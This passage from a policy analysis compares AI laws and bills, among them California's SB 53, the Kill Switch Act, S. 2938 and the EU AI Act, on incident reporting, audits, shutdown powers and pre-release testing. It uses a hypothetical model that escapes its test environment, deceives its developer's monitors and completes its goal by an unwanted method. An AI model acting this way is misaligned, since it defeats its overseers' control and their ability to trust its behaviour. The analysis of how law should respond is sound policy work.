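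California's SB 53 would require an incident report only if the model had also deceived the developer's monitors and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report would then be due on the Tuesday two weeks later. Otherwise the escape might appear in the developer's next summary of risks from internal use, normally sent every three months, though a company could argue that a test is not internal use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need incident reports so that they can intervene before a catastrophe, and a summary sent up to three months later serves that purpose poorly.

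The Kill Switch Act would probably impose no duty, for several reasons:

- In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a covered company must make "such technology" available to others. Nobody outside the developer can use this model yet.
- The bill excludes structured testing. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which helps the department once the model has left that environment, but it does not define "other structured testing", which helps the developer.
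- The model may have been pursuing the goal its developer set, completing the test, by a method the developer did not want.

If the department won on every point, the developer would have to report by the same Tuesday as in California, and the department could order it to suspend the model. A developer that reported late might still avoid a fine, because under the bill a trivial violation carries no fine if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

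S. 2938 does not require developers to report incidents. The escape would meet the bill's definition of loss of control in more than one way, because the model operated beyond its intended scope and broke its operators' rules. But the Energy Department would have to find out about it some other way and then ask for information. A developer that cooperated could release the model on schedule, but one that refused could owe at least $1 million a day.

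### Which tools have become law

Much of the enacted law deals with documents. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, companies write and publish a safety framework, and assess and mitigate risks. This agreement is weaker evidence of good policy than it looks, because the nine texts are not independent judgements about what works. Anthropic wrote its proposal to inform the legislators, and several of the bills mirror what companies were already doing.

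The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that sponsors of state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. The incidents of 2026 revived interest in liability in Congress. On 7 October, for example, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of the new liability proposals had become law by early December.

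Shutdown powers have had a similar history. CSIS found that the kill switch had "lost traction" after SB 1047 and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included one. Its analysis ended in June 2026, a month before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

Outside audits have come closest to moving from proposal to accepted practice. Legislators removed audit requirements from California's SB 53 and, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition, from New York's RAISE Act. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement, and a Michigan bill would also require audits.

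In the American states, generally only mild measures have passed, but the EU enacted large fines and the power to recall a model. European legislators may have found it easier to be strict because most of the companies affected were American, and because the rules were a small part of a much larger act. The first explanation doesn't work for South Korea, which also regulates mostly foreign developers but set very low fines.

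Researchers disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. One principle is data stewardship, which SB 53 was not mainly designed to address, so a low score is not always a fault in the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings describes disclosure as a source of information that later AI policy will need.

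The escape example is a problem for the Brookings argument, because SB 53 might not require developers to report an accident as instructive as this one. Legislators could widen the reporting duty without abandoning disclosure.

### Who judges the risk

The laws in force mostly let the developer decide how much risk to accept, although EU officials can require changes. The FRONTIER Act would let officials and private verifiers make more of that judgement, while S. 2938 would let the company decide whether to release a system. The two bans would leave developers almost no discretion and give officials a great deal, since officials would have to decide which systems had a forbidden trait or skill.

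The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, required assessment by an independent third party, while the EU relies on a manufacturer's own declaration. This contrast is reasonable for ordinary regulated products, but the center acknowledges that it does not fit general-purpose AI well. The Code normally calls for outside evaluators to examine the most powerful models, and the Commission can appoint its own.

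Regardless of who judges the risk, the government usually depends on the developer to notice and report an incident. The main other sources are whistleblowers, victims of a break-in and government inspectors. The SAFE AI Act draft would reduce this dependence the most by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

### Reaching models before release

A law that takes effect only at release would not cover accidents like the one in the example. California's law, the FRONTIER Act and, on the Commission's reading, the EU's AI Act cover some risks from unreleased models. The two bans would apply throughout development. The prohibition in S. 2938 applies only to release, and the Kill Switch Act barely covers unreleased models.

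Developers increasingly give a new model to a few partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving an outsider access mainly to evaluate or develop a model would not count as deployment, so the public report would not be required. For other releases that had to stay confidential for security reasons, the developer could delay publication if it sent the report to the Under Secretary first. That seems a good compromise, since officials would learn about the model while the public waited.

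In the United States, government testing before release still depends on agreement with the companies. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. S. 2938 and the SAFE AI Act draft would require federal testing.
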